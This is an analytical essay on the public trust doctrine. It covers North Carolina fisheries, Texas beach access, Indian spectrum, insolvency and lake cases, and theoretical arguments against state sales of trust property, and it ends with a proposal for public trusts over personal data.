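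Judges disagree about how literally to take the word "trust". Pennsylvania's highest court had relied on private trust law, while Collins declined to. He still held the state to a duty that a private trustee would recognise, the duty to monitor the trust property. When the state argued that the plaintiffs could not prove their case because so much of the data was missing, Collins replied that collecting the data was part of the state's job, so the gaps were evidence of bad management. Otherwise a trustee could protect itself by not monitoring the property.

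The state had a better point when it complained that the appeal judges' phrases gave the court no standard to apply. A judge cannot easily tell whether officials are keeping fish safe "for all time". Collins answered that the state's own witnesses had testified that the standard was long-term viability. That is a good answer in North Carolina, because the legislature's 1997 act had adopted a standard that biologists know how to apply. Without the act, Collins would have had to choose a standard himself, and the state could have accused him of making fisheries policy.

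The evidence was also one-sided. The state presented no expert to defend its management as a whole. It relied mainly on its own employees, and Collins excluded many of their opinions. Paul (2026), a critic sympathetic to commercial fishing, argues in *Bad optics and bad politics with fisheries decision* that the state barely defended itself and that the plaintiffs really want to end inshore net fishing. A better defence might have narrowed the ruling, but it would still have had to explain the admissions by the state's employees.

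The ruling itself does not ban shrimp trawling, restrict gillnets or change any season or quota, according to National Fisherman's *Judge finds decades of failures in coastal fisheries management*. Collins left remedies to a second phase and gave the two sides 45 days to submit a joint report on how to proceed. By late September the state had appealed, arguing that Collins had overlooked climate change and budget limits, according to *State appeals court ruling that found it failed its constitutional duty* (Weston, 2026). On 28 November, *In wake of court ruling that state failed to protect fisheries* (Tabb, 2026) described the case as still in "legal limbo".

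The argument about budgets raises the same difficulty as *Juliana*. Collins found that the state did not adequately enforce its fishing laws, with only 58 marine patrol officers for 2.5 million acres of water. If the remedy is more officers, a judge would have to tell the legislature to pay for them. Collins could postpone that problem because he decided first whether the state had breached its duty.

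Collins found that the state had breached the unwritten trust as well as both clauses, so formally the trust alone was enough for the plaintiffs to win. But he measured all three duties by long-term viability, so he never had to decide what the trust would require by itself. The Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation's *Landmark Ruling Reached in North Carolina Coastal Fisheries Lawsuit* counts 24 states with a constitutional right to hunt and fish. Plaintiffs in other states would have fewer legal grounds to rely on.

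### Who holds the trustee to its duty

Collins found that North Carolina's fisheries agency had stopped considering long-term viability in its daily work, although the law still required it. Nie, Landres and Bryan (2020), in *The Public Trust in Wildlife*, describe a similar gap in 13 western states. The states' wildlife agencies say they hold wild animals in trust for the public, but this influences their decisions much less than the language suggests. An agency can call itself a trustee and then set a hunting quota as it would under an ordinary statute. States also have another reason to call themselves trustees, because doing so strengthens their claim to manage wildlife without federal interference.

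A neglectful agency is easier to correct if members of the public can sue it. In California, anyone may sue over harm to the trust, and North Carolina's appeal judges let citizens sue the state directly. In 2009, 77 per cent of Texas voters approved a constitutional amendment that guarantees public access to the state's beaches but states that it gives private parties no right to sue.

Four years later, the legislature passed a law that allowed the closure of Boca Chica Beach during launches by the rocket company SpaceX. An environmental group, SaveRGV, sued in 2021 over the closures of the beach and the only road to it. The Sierra Club and the Carrizo/Comecrudo Nation of Texas later joined the case. Langford and Lindell (2026) report in *Texas Supreme Court blocks bid to stop SpaceX beach closures* that the court unanimously ruled against the groups on 19 June 2026. It held that, as private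 parties, they could not use the amendment to challenge the closures. The court did not decide whether the 2013 law violates the constitution.

Texans thus have a written right to the beach, but a private group has less power to enforce it than North Carolina's anglers had under an unwritten trust. One argument for the Texas rule is that beaches sometimes have to close for good reasons, and a state may not want to defend every closure in court. But the rule works badly when the officials who could enforce the right defend the closures instead, as the Texas attorney general did after joining this case.

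Justice Rebeca Huddle, who wrote the opinion, left the tribe free to argue in a separate lawsuit that the closures interfere with its members' religious practice. Someone fined for walking onto the closed beach might also be able to raise the amendment as a defence. In Wisconsin, Paul Florsheim did not need a right to sue, because the village had taken him to court.

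## Radio spectrum and an artificial lake in India

In Texas, a private group cannot enforce the public's written right to use the beach. Getting a case before the Supreme Court of India is far easier. In 1996 the court took up a case because of a newspaper article and used it to adopt the public trust doctrine. It has since applied the doctrine to radio spectrum and to a lake that a local ruler built in 1799.

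### A motel on the Beas

The article, in the *Indian Express*, concerned Span Motels, a company linked to the family of the politician Kamal Nath. The company had built a club beside the Beas, a fast river in the Himalayan state of Himachal Pradesh, on land it had no right to occupy, including public forest. In April 1994, while Nath was India's environment minister, the state leased the land to the company. The Beas flooded the following year, and the company used bulldozers to divert the river from its property.

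In *M. C. Mehta v. Kamal Nath*, Justice Kuldip Singh held that the state had committed a "patent breach of public trust" by leasing such fragile land to the company. He cancelled the lease, told the state to restore the land and ordered the company to pay towards the cost. He relied largely on American authorities, quoting the Mono Lake judgment and adopting Sax's three limits on a trustee, including the ban on selling trust property "even for a fair cash equivalent". He reasoned that the doctrine applied in India because Indian law derives from English common law, which includes it. This reasoning was weak because the limits on what a government could give away came from American judges, not English ones.

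Singh described the state as trustee of every natural resource that is "by nature meant for public use", a much wider category than navigable water. He thought everyone should have free use of these resources, and that the government should keep them out of private ownership and commercial use unless a court found an exception necessary for the public good. These rules suit a riverbank but are hard to apply to radio spectrum, which phone companies use to make money and cannot share with everyone.

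### Why radio spectrum is scarce

Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that phones, broadcasters and wireless internet use to send signals. In *State Bank of India v. Union of India and Others* (2026), the Supreme Court of India calls it "an invisible rainbow of radio waves" and gives three reasons why the usable part is limited. Frequencies differ in how they travel, so one that suits a mobile network may be useless for another job. Existing equipment cannot use some frequencies efficiently. Finally, two networks that transmit on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other. Governments therefore decide who may transmit on which frequency, and a United Nations agency, the International Telecommunication Union, coordinates their decisions.

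Spectrum is scarce in a different way from fish. A phone company can transmit on a frequency for twenty years without depleting it. Indian judges have described this inconsistently. In 2012 the Supreme Court called spectrum "renewable", and in 2026 it called the electromagnetic spectrum "non-renewable" shortly before quoting the earlier passage. A government can still waste spectrum by leaving it idle, or lose control of it by granting it away for too long. In that respect it resembles the Chicago harbour more than North Carolina's fisheries.

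### The 122 licences

India opened its phone networks to private companies in the 1990s, and at first awarded licences and spectrum together by competitive tender. In January 2008 the telecommunications department, under the minister A. Raja, handed out 122 licences on a first-come-first-served basis. According to India Environment Portal's *Judgement of the Supreme Court of India regarding grant of Unified Access* (2012), it charged a price that officials had fixed in 2001, when far fewer Indians had mobile phones.

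A campaigning organisation and an opposition politician asked the Supreme Court to cancel the licences, and Justice Singhvi (2012) did so on 2 February 2012 in *Centre for Public Interest Litigation v. Union of India*. One question was whether Raja had changed the rules of the queue, without consulting the telecom regulator, to favour some applicants. Governance Now's *SC scraps 122 2G spectrum licences granted under Raja's tenure* (2012) quotes the court's conclusion that the process was "totally arbitrary and unconstitutional". The court also fined three companies 50 million rupees each for selling shares after getting their licences, and told the regulator to propose a new method of allocation. A criminal court acquitted Raja of corruption in 2017.

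Singhvi reasoned that natural resources belong to the people, and the state legally owns them on the people's behalf. The state may distribute them, but only in ways that respect equality and the public trust. First-come, first-served allocation can look fair and still fail this test if officials decide when applications open and who hears about it first. Charging an outdated price adds to the problem because the successful applicants collect a gain that should have gone to the public.

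The department therefore breached the trust by how it chose the companies and what it charged them. The court did not object to private companies using spectrum for profit. Article 14 of India's constitution, which guarantees equality, might have been enough to cancel the licences without the public trust doctrine. The doctrine helps explain why the public had a grievance, and not only the companies that lost their place in the queue. It had also changed since the riverbank case, *Kamal Nath*, in which a fair price could not justify selling trust property. In the 2012 case, the lack of a fair price was a large part of the complaint.

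### Whether a trustee must hold an auction

The licence judgment left unclear whether India now had to auction everything it held in trust, from coal to land. Later in 2012 the government asked the Supreme Court for an advisory opinion. A bench of five judges answered that the constitution requires no single method, and that courts should judge each allocation on its facts.

The opinion, which the Supreme Court of India quoted at length in 2026, treats transferring natural resources as "a policy decision" for the executive. The state has more freedom in how it allocates them if the policy has a social or welfare purpose. It could presumably give frequencies to an ambulance service free of charge. If it gives scarce resources to profit-maximising companies, a method that is not competitive and does not maximise revenue "may be arbitrary", and a court may strike it down.

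This leaves little of Sax's rule against selling. According to the 2026 judgment, the opinion bars the state from parting with a natural resource unless its policy has a social or welfare purpose. The passage quoted in the judgment is less strict, since it would allow a purely commercial allocation if the state held a proper auction.

### Aircel's insolvency

Aircel was a mid-sized mobile operator. Three companies in its group held twenty-year licences dated December 2006. In auctions between 2010 and 2016, the group paid Rs 6,249 crore for rights to use particular frequencies. In 2014 Indian lenders, including the State Bank of India, agreed to lend the group Rs 13,729 crore.

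When the telecommunications department tried to collect Aircel's unpaid licence fees, the group filed for insolvency. By March 2018 a tribunal had admitted all three of its companies to insolvency proceedings, which froze claims against Aircel while an independent professional took over and looked for a buyer. The department claimed Rs 9,894 crore. In June 2020 the tribunal approved a rescue plan from UV Asset Reconstruction Company. The Daily Brief's *SBI fights the court on what a telecom loan means* (2026) reports that UV would pay Rs 19,600 crore against financial debts of about Rs 59,000 crore, and that the plan assumed the spectrum rights would go to the new owner.

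The Supreme Court was then trying to make the whole industry pay its arrears to the government. Aircel and other insolvent operators together owed nearly Rs 39,000 crore, and the court suspected that some had filed for insolvency to escape the debt. It asked the insolvency appeal tribunal whether spectrum could be part of insolvency proceedings. The tribunal ruled that Aircel's right to use spectrum was an asset that could pass to a buyer, but only after someone had paid the government's dues. Both sides appealed.

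The lenders accepted that the government owned the spectrum, but argued that Aircel owned a right to earn money from it for a fixed term. The government had let operators trade such rights since 2015, and Airtel, a larger rival, bought some of Aircel's in 2016. The department had also signed an agreement with Aircel and the State Bank of India that let the bank treat the licence as security. The lenders added that the insolvency code overrides conflicting laws, and that because the department had filed its claim like any other creditor, it could not then demand to be paid before the others.

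Justices P. S. Narasimha and Atul Chandurkar ruled against the lenders on 13 February 2026. They held that insolvency proceedings cannot touch spectrum, even when a company lists it as an asset in its accounts. Their argument had three main steps:

- The government holds spectrum as trustee for the people, and an 1885 statute gives it the exclusive privilege of running telecommunications. A licence is a contract in form, but it gives the operator only a "limited, conditional and revocable privilege".
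- An accountant lists something as an asset if the company controls the income from it. The insolvency code asks who owns it, and leaves out things that a company may use under a contract but that belong to someone else.
- Telecommunications law already settles who may hold spectrum, how they may transfer it and what they owe. Parliament never meant the insolvency code to rewrite those rules.

The second step is the weakest. The lenders had never said that Aircel owned the frequencies, and the code's list of what creditors can share in a liquidation includes "contractual rights". The court reproduced that list, then concluded that because Aircel had no title to spectrum, it did not own its right to use spectrum either, which was the point in dispute. Shreyas Gupta, a lawyer at the Indian firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, makes the same objection by comparing spectrum with mining. A company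 with a mining lease does not own the minerals, but its lease is valuable and an insolvency process can deal with it.

The third step is more persuasive. If an operator could shed its arrears through insolvency, the buyer would get public frequencies for which nobody had fully paid, and other operators would be tempted to do the same. The lenders also could not claim surprise, because Aircel's 2006 licence already barred any transfer until it had cleared its dues. But this reasoning supports the tribunal's compromise just as well, since the government would have been paid before any transfer and the lenders could have shared any remaining value of the rights.

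### Owning a resource and holding a licence

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights: to use a thing, keep others out, sell it, borrow against it and hold it indefinitely. Someone can have several of these without being the owner. Aircel, for example, could use its frequencies, take the profits and, with permission, sell its remaining years of use to another operator.

| | Owner of a field | Aircel's right to use spectrum |
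|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Indefinitely | Twenty years |
| Transfer to someone else | At the owner's choice | On the government's conditions, after all dues are clear |
| How the government can end it | By acquiring the land, normally for compensation | By revoking the licence for breach, unpaid fees, public interest or security |
| What creditors can claim in insolvency | The field | Nothing, under the 2026 judgment |

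With a licence of this kind, a trustee can let others use a resource and still control it. Justice Harlan had read the Chicago harbour grant as such a licence. But because the trustee keeps control, investors have less to rely on. The Daily Brief compares Aircel's right to use spectrum with a 99-year lease of government land, which banks lend against every day. Gupta expects lenders to reconsider what they charge companies whose main asset is a government concession, such as one for a mine or an oil field.

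A country can distinguish between using spectrum and owning it without a public trust. The judgment cites an American statute of 1934 that provides for the use of radio channels "but not the ownership thereof". It is also unclear how much of the Indian ruling depends on the trust. If the court was mainly interpreting two statutes, parliament can amend them and let insolvent operators sell their spectrum rights. Gupta thinks the court has set a constitutional limit that parliament would have to address. The judges' remark about what parliament intended supports the narrower reading, that they were mainly interpreting the statutes.

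### The challenges since February

The State Bank of India asked the court in March 2026 to review its decision. According to TelecomTalk, the bank complains that the judges never decided whether lenders have a valid security interest in the right to use spectrum. The judges also left unclear the status of the arrears owed to the government. Gupta argues that those debts have in effect gained a "super-priority" over all others, because nobody can transfer spectrum without paying them. The court formally held only that spectrum falls outside the insolvency process.

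Tijori Alerts reports that on 28 July the court dismissed review petitions by two other insolvent operators, Reliance Communications and Reliance Telecom, endangering rescue plans that relied on selling their spectrum. Indian courts grant a review only for an error that is plain from the record, so the dismissal is weak evidence of whether the judges would reach the same result if the case were reargued in full.

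### Futala Lake

A ruler created Futala Lake, in the city of Nagpur, by damming a stream in 1799 to supply water. In recent years the city's authorities installed a musical fountain, a floating restaurant and an artificial banyan tree that serves as a screen for light shows. They also built a viewing gallery on the bank and planned a large parking building nearby. An environmental group, the Swacch Association, sued to have the structures removed, arguing that they violated India's wetland rules and the public trust.

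The wetland rules exclude man-made water bodies built for irrigation or drinking water, so Futala was not legally a wetland. But in 2017 the Supreme Court had ordered protection for 201,503 sites on a national list, including Futala. The Bombay High Court therefore barred permanent construction inside the lake and told the authorities to keep it clean, but left the existing structures alone.

Justice Anjaria, writing for a bench of three, dismissed the association's appeal in *Swacch Association, Nagpur v. The State of Maharashtra* on 7 October 2025. The association said that builders had dumped 7,000 tonnes of concrete stones in the water to support the tree. The authorities put the figure at 350 tonnes and said the association had taken its number from a newspaper. The tree covers about 0.5% of the lake. Anjaria held that the tree was a temporary structure because it had no foundations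 and the authorities could remove it at any time. He also noted that the association had never challenged the official permissions and had not shown that the viewing gallery did any ecological harm.

After approving the structures, Anjaria extended the doctrine. He wrote that it "need not be limited to the natural bodies" such as lakes and rivers, and could cover man-made ones too. He required that the artificial bodies be "created from natural resources", benefit the environment and be "eco-friendly in their existence", so the first phrase alone does not support a public trust over anything people make. Two paragraphs later he listed "artificially created natural objects, waterbodies, lakes, wetlands, etc." and again required that people have made them from nature or natural resources.

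The test depends mostly on the environmental conditions. The origin of the materials cannot be enough, since a car is also made of metal and oil from the ground. A reservoir full of fish qualifies, but a car park does not, however useful it is to the public. The "etc." leaves some room, perhaps for a planted forest, but it follows a list of man-made things that resemble nature. The wording therefore gives little support for putting software or an AI model in trust.

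The extension may not have been necessary to the result either. The 2017 order already supported the High Court's restrictions, and the association would have lost its appeal whether or not the trust covered artificial lakes. Anjaria did say, however, that protecting a lake outside the legal definition of a wetland reflects the public trust.

### Who gains from the trust

Paul Florsheim could walk along Lake Michigan for free, but the Indian public cannot use Aircel's old frequencies in that way. Much of the public's benefit comes as money, so a great deal depends on what the government does with it. When the Supreme Court of India referred the Aircel questions to the tribunal, it asked whether the government held spectrum as "cestui que trust", and the tribunal answered that it did. The phrase is an old legal term for the beneficiary of a trust, not the trustee. This was surely a slip, since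 the tribunal elsewhere called the government the trustee, but critics of the spectrum cases could say that the government has in practice been the beneficiary.

The court traced the government's duty to seek the best price partly to a 1972 case about liquor licences, in which judges said that a state may seek the best available price for its valuable rights. This is an odd source, because the case was about a state's power to raise revenue and didn't involve property held in trust for the public. In 2026 the court answered the worry about revenue by pointing to a fund that supports universal phone service, and inferred that money from spectrum is meant to go back into serving the common good. But the statute requires only that licence payments include a contribution to the fund, so the government can spend the rest as it likes. Pennsylvania's highest court was much stricter about how its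 state could spend gas royalties.

A trustee that wants revenue may also hold back the resource. After the 2012 judgment, an association of mobile operators and Idea Cellular went to court because the government was not auctioning all the spectrum it had recovered. They argued that this created an artificial scarcity and pushed up the minimum bids, according to Vantage Asia's *2G spectrum auctions*. The operators wanted cheaper spectrum, but their complaint resembles one of Justice Field's objections to the Chicago grant, which was partly that the railroad could postpone building docks for as long as it liked. A government with a monopoly of spectrum can similarly delay releasing it.

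This criticism does not fit the Aircel case perfectly. The State Bank of India is mostly government-owned, so the public bears part of any loss anyway. And if the lenders had won outright, they would have recovered more of their money partly by selling the right to use a public resource for which Aircel had not paid its fees. Collecting those fees is part of a trustee's job. The criticism is stronger against the court's refusal to let lenders share in whatever was left after the government was paid.

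Critics also complain that judges invoke the trust to approve what the state already wanted. Futala Lake is the best example, because the court expanded the doctrine in the same judgment that let the authorities keep every structure. But the courts cancelled the motel lease in 1996 and all 122 licences in 2012. Judges had reason to suspect favouritism in both cases, because a minister's family had links to the motel and officials had changed the queue for licences. At Futala, the association had little evidence of harm and was asking judges to overrule a project for which officials had obtained every permission. So far, Indian courts have used the trust more effectively to undo suspicious deals than to question ordinary policy.

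## Why forbid a state to sell

Courts have given different reasons for limiting what a state may do with trust property. Chief Justice Kirkpatrick thought that granting away New Jersey's tidal waters would deprive every citizen of a common right. Justice Field feared that a railroad would control Chicago's harbour and that no later legislature could take it back. Indian judges objected to private use of a fragile riverbank in 1996, but in 2012 they objected mostly to an outdated price and a manipulated queue. *The Public Trust Doctrine in Environmental and Natural Resources Law* (Blumm, Wood and Dernbach, 2025) counts more than fifty versions of the doctrine in the United States alone. It finds that under every version, judges look closely at government decisions to privatise or develop public resources.

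The facts of these cases are more alike than the reasoning. A large, scattered public had an interest in the resource, and the government favoured a few people in a way that would be hard to undo. These facts explain why a court might examine a sale carefully, but not yet why it should forbid a sale at a fair price.

### Blocking a sale that both sides want

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) distinguish three ways the law can protect an entitlement (something the law says a person may have or do). Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take it without the holder's agreement by paying an amount that a court or other public body sets. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not transfer it even to a willing buyer. All three can apply to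 one house. The owner can normally sell it, the government can take it and pay compensation, and the owner cannot make a valid sale while drunk.

An inalienability rule, which forbids a sale, needs a special defence because a willing buyer and a willing seller both expect to gain. Illinois wanted docks and a share of the receipts, and the railroad wanted the lakebed. A judge who stops such a bargain has to show that someone else would lose by it, or that the seller's judgement is unreliable. Economists had given inalienability little attention when Susan Rose-Ackerman called it "the stepchild of law and economics" in 1985.

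Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons for banning some sales. A landowner who sells to a polluter harms neighbours who are too numerous to get together and pay him not to sell. The state could charge the polluter for the damage, but if the charge would be too high for any buyer to pay, a ban is simpler. Some harms have no acceptable price, such as the distress people feel when someone sells himself into slavery. People may also want to limit their own future choices, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, and a bill of rights can work in this way. Calabresi and Melamed also warn that any ban on sales makes some people richer and others poorer, so its supporters may have motives they do not mention.

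The defence based on harm to others suits a harbour particularly well. Boat owners are formally part of the seller, since the legislature acts for them, but like the polluter's neighbours, they bear the loss and have little say in the deal.

A ban on sale does not have to be total. *Limited Inalienability Rules* (Porat and Sugarman 2019) describes a rule under which the holder may transfer an entitlement but always keeps the right to cancel the transfer without penalty. Field's suggestion that the harbour grant was "subject to revocation" comes close to this rule.

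### Things that gain value from being open

Rose (1994), in *Property and Persuasion*, argues that some resources become more valuable as more people use them, whereas the usual case for private property is that people overuse what they share and have little reason to invest in it. Some English villages had a customary right to dance on a privately owned field, and a dance gets better as more villagers join in. Trade also improves as more people take part, because each new trader gives the others more chances to exchange and specialise, and the number of traders isn't limited by a village's population. Roads and harbours are therefore most valuable when anyone can use them.

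Rose's other premise is that a private owner could exploit this value by holding out for a high price. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate the problem with a tract of land divided among 1,000 owners, each of whom values their parcel at $8,000. The 100,000 people of a nearby town would pay $100 each for a park there. The park would cost $8 million and be worth $10 million, but the sale could still fail if enough owners demanded a share of the extra $2 million. Roads are even more vulnerable to holdouts, because one owner in the middle can block the whole route.

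Rose finds the same worry in nineteenth-century American law. The public could acquire a right to a narrow path through long use, but usually not a right to wander across an open field. A path's owner could exploit travellers who depended on it, whereas people crossing open country could go around. Rose reasons that public use creates the extra value of a busy route, so the public deserves that value.

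Her two conditions fit shipping much better than swimming, because a swimmer can usually find another beach if one owner turns them away. In *Blundell v. Catterall*, an English case of 1821, the court refused to recognise a public right to take horse-drawn bathing machines across a private shore. One judge noted that shore owners were willing to let people bathe for a fee. Rose replies that communities become attached to particular places. Chicagoans, for example, care whether the Cubs play baseball at Wrigley Field. Her reply applies better to Florsheim, with his long attachment to one stretch of shore, than to a tourist.

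Fisheries fit Rose's argument even less well, since each additional boat leaves fewer fish for the others. She notes that nineteenth-century lawyers ranked fishing below navigation as a public right, and that governments eventually took over managing it. Her argument therefore gives little support to the North Carolina ruling. In *Romans, Roads* (Rose, 2003), she suggests that the case for open access should be stronger for ideas than for land, because overuse is less likely to waste them.

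Rose admits that it is hard to know whether public use is worth more, because the public never has to bid for it. An early nineteenth-century Massachusetts court gave boats' right to use an inlet priority over a bridge that obstructed it. The court said it did not matter that few boats went there or that the bridge was more useful to the public.

Regulation is a bigger problem for using Rose's argument to forbid sales. Nineteenth-century law let private companies own toll roads if they served everyone and charged reasonable rates. If that works, a state could sell its harbour and regulate the docking charges, much as Justice Shiras proposed. Rose thinks the trust and the police power protect the same publicly created value. Her argument is therefore a good reason to keep a harbour open, but a weaker reason for the state to keep owning it.

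### Giveaways as takings in reverse

Richard Epstein starts from the private owner's right to compensation. If a government takes a farmer's land for a road, everyone gets the road, so everyone should help pay for the land. In *Public Trust Doctrine, The Government, the Economy, and the Constitution* (Epstein, 1987), he applies similar reasoning to public property. When a government hands it over for too little, he argues, some citizens receive "disproportionate benefits" and others "disproportionate losses" (quoted in Chase, 2010, *The Illinois Central Public Trust Doctrine and Federal Common Law*). Epstein bases the Chicago ruling on the Equal Protection Clause, the federal constitution's guarantee that states will treat people equally, although Justice Field did not cite it.

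In 2013, a Utah judge similarly took the test for whether regulation amounts to a taking of private property and reversed it to protect the public. Craig (2015), in *What the Public Trust Doctrine Can Teach Us About the Police Power*, explains that Utah gives the public a right to float on all the state's waters, no matter who owns the land beneath them. The court had to decide whether the legislature could restrict this right so heavily that it effectively disposed of it.

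Epstein's argument supports requiring a fair price rather than banning sales. It fits the Indian licence case well, but not *Kamal Nath*, in which the court ruled out even a fairly priced sale. It also depends on knowing what a harbour is worth, but harbours sell too rarely to establish a market price.

The comparison with a taking also fails because the public's elected representatives agreed to the sale, while the farmer did not agree to give up his field. Epstein can answer this only by doubting that legislators represent the public when a well-organised buyer is lobbying them, which was also Sax's concern. Compensation differs too, because the farmer receives the money for his own field. If Illinois sells a harbour at full value and spends the proceeds in the south of the state, the boatmen of Chicago still lose.

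### What one legislature may not do to the next

Field argued that legislators could not give away control of a harbour because their successors would need it. He relied on the Ohio county-seat case, and the Court had reasoned similarly about the Mississippi lottery. This argument holds for a harbour only if each legislature must receive certain powers intact from the one before, and owning the harbour's bed is part of such a power. Chase reports that the legal scholar Douglas Grant bases the Chicago ruling on both this reserved-powers doctrine and the Contract Clause.

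Almost any important decision binds later governments to some extent. A legislature that sells an army barracks or issues thirty-year bonds leaves its successors with fewer choices, and nobody thinks those acts are void. A rule against selling binds them too, since it stops a later majority that wants to sell. Supporters of the rule can reply that a sale restricts later governments more. A state that keeps its harbour can still lease it, develop it or leave it alone, but after a sale it would have to buy the harbour back first. This is a good reply, but keeping a harbour without improving it can also deprive the next generation of decades of trade.

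According to Rose, Joseph Angell, who published a treatise on tidelands in 1826, agreed that the English king could not grant away the public's fishing rights but thought Parliament could, because a legislature is the public in its organised form. In his view, denying that the legislature can give up a right means denying that the right belongs to the public. New York's courts took this position for most of the nineteenth century. Angell's argument is convincing if the public means only the people now alive, but much less so if it includes their grandchildren, who did not elect the legislature that made the sale.

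### The state as a fiduciary

The legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent argue more broadly that the relationship between a state and the people under its power is fiduciary, because officials have wide discretion over people who depend on how they use it. Officials may therefore exercise public power only on the people's behalf. On this account, a harbour trust is one instance of a duty that covers everything a government does.

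Parts of the idea are much older. *Proprietary and Sovereign Public Trust Obligations* (Blumm and Engel, 2018) cites Hale's view that the king had authority over waterways mainly to protect the people and promote their welfare, not for his own profit. It also quotes Judge Aiken, who wrote in *Juliana* that "public trust" in its broadest sense means that no government may legitimately "abdicate its core sovereign powers".

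The theory is so broad that it is hard to use against a particular sale. A state also holds its police cars on the people's behalf, and it sells them when they wear out. Private trustees are often allowed to sell trust property too. A fiduciary duty rules out corrupt and careless sales, but it doesn't explain why an honest, well-priced sale of a harbour would be wrong.

The duty of loyalty is also hard to apply when beneficiaries disagree. Shippers want docks, swimmers want clean water, and taxpayers may prefer the money. The state has no will, as a private trustee might, setting out whom to favour. Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that a duty may rule out some choices without identifying the best one. A legislature that ignored the swimmers would breach its duty, even if reasonable people disagreed about how much weight the swimmers should get.

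### One harbour at three prices

Suppose a harbour is open to everyone and worth 100 million dollars to the public, counting the trade that depends on it. A company offers to buy it and could then close it or charge whatever it liked. As the offered price rises, the four arguments lead to different conclusions about whether to forbid the sale.

| Reason for limiting sales | May the state sell for 10 million? | For 100 million? | For 150 million? |
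|---|---|---|---|
| The harbour is worth most when open, and an owner could hold out (Rose) | No | No | Only if it really is worth more in exclusive use |
| A giveaway wrongs the public as a taking wrongs an owner (Epstein) | No | Yes | Yes |
| No legislature may bind its successors | No | No | No |
| Officials hold all power for the people (Criddle and Fox-Decent) | No | Doubtful | Probably, with safeguards |

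At a price of 10 million, the public loses 90 million, and all four arguments rule out the sale. At 100 million, Epstein's objection no longer applies, at least if the money reaches the people who lose the harbour. A fiduciary would still hesitate, since the public gains nothing overall and takes on the risk that officials will spend the money badly.

Rose's answer at 150 million depends on why the company would pay so much. If it wants to build a shipyard worth more than all the present traffic, the harbour is no longer most valuable when open, and her argument does not apply. If it plans instead to collect high tolls from foreign ships that have no other port nearby, the figure of 100 million left out what the harbour is worth to foreigners, and her objection stands. A fiduciary could accept 150 million if the state invested the money for later generations as well, since spending it all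 before the next election would leave them with neither the harbour nor the money.

The argument about successors concerns control, so price does not affect it. Under that argument, the state could grant a lease or licence at any of the three prices, provided that it could end it. Whether the buyer should get a refund is a separate question. Suppose the state sells the harbour for 150 million, cancels the sale five years later and keeps the money. The company has then paid 150 million for five years' use. Rasband, in the *University of Colorado Law Review*, calls a doctrine that lets states revoke grants without compensation "analytically indefensible".

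That criticism is persuasive when the buyer paid a full price in good faith, and the argument about successors does not require the state to keep the money. The state could return the price, less a fair charge for the years of use, and pay for any useful docks. But a poor state might then be unable to afford to take its harbour back.

### Trusts over things the state does not own

In the harbour example, the state owns the resource it might sell. Blumm and Engel argue that this covers only half the doctrine. In what they call the proprietary trust, the state's duties come from owning the resource, usually the bed of navigable water. In the sovereign trust, the duties come from being a government, and they can apply to a resource whose land is privately owned. The state cannot sell what it does not own, but it can still breach its duty by letting a private owner extinguish the public's right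 to use the resource.

They trace the sovereign trust to *Lamprey v. Metcalf*, an 1893 Minnesota Supreme Court case. Minnesota claimed 300 acres of dried-up lakebed from two private owners and lost. Justice William Mitchell then discussed public rights more generally, although the decision did not require it. He thought that waters suitable for pleasure boating should count as navigable, and that giving them all to private owners under an old, narrow test would be "a great wrong upon the public for all time".

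Courts in other states used his reasoning to open water above private land. In the 1970s the Idaho Supreme Court upheld the public's right to boat and wade in a creek with a privately owned bed. *Movrich v. Lobermeier*, a 2018 Wisconsin case, concerned an artificial lake whose bed belonged to the plaintiffs' neighbours. Under the trust, the plaintiffs could use the water like any other members of the public, but they could not fix a pier to their neighbours' lakebed.

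*Lamprey* is awkward evidence that a trust can exist without state ownership, because Mitchell said that the state owned the beds of navigable waters. His court repeated the point in 1914, in a passage that Blumm and Engel themselves quote. The later cases are better evidence.

Oregon has argued for both a narrow and a broad trust. In a dispute over Oswego Lake, a 400-acre lake near Portland that was closed to the public, the state argued that the trust covered only submerged land it owned, and it won in two lower courts. In January 2018 it sued the chemical company Monsanto over pollution in the Willamette River, describing itself as "the trustee of all natural resources" within its borders. A broad trust helps a state that wants damages, but it is inconvenient when it would require the state to provide public access.

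Blumm and Engel want courts to extend the sovereign trust to groundwater and the atmosphere. Their established examples mostly involve water and wild animals, which private landowners never fully owned. A public right to use water takes relatively little from a landowner who never controlled it, but a similar right would take much more from someone who had made or bought the whole resource and could previously keep everyone out.

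### Tests for a trust good

The arguments suggest five tests for deciding whether a state should hold something in trust:

- Do large numbers of people use it, and does it become more valuable as more of them do? Rose's argument depends on this. The other three do not, which is why they can cover a fishery.
- Could a private owner shut people out or charge them what it liked, with no good substitute available and no effective way to regulate it? This matters most to Rose. Epstein would object to a giveaway even if the public had plenty of alternatives.
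- Would the public receive less than it gave up? For Epstein this settles the matter, and a fiduciary would also have to ask. It is irrelevant to the argument about successors.
- Would the transfer remove a power that later governments will need, in a way they could not reverse? The argument about successors depends on this, while Epstein would allow such a transfer at a full price.
- Does the state own it, or does the public already have a right in it that limits private ownership? A proprietary trust requires state ownership, while a sovereign trust can rest on the public's right alone. If neither exists, creating a trust takes something from the present owner, and Epstein's own principle would require the state to pay for it.

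## Whether data and AI models could be trust property

The most developed legal argument for putting something digital in a public trust concerns personal data, meaning information that singles out one person from others. In *The Public Trust in Data*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2022) proposes that American states and cities become trustees of the data their residents generate. The trusts would start with location data from phones, ride-hailing apps and street sensors, and could later add data from social networks, online shops and smart speakers. A legislature or city council would create the trust by passing a law, so judges would not have to derive it from past cases.

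### How personal data resembles a lake

A company can use records of a million people's bus journeys to decide where to open a shop, but one person's record is worth almost nothing. Huq thinks data therefore resembles navigable water or clean air, which are hard to divide into useful private parcels. Residents create the data together, mostly without meaning to, and he uses John Locke's theory that people own what they mix their labour with to argue that residents own the data in common. Data also lasts for generations. A few firms gain a little from each of millions of people and so build up great wealth and influence, an imbalance similar to one that worried Sax.

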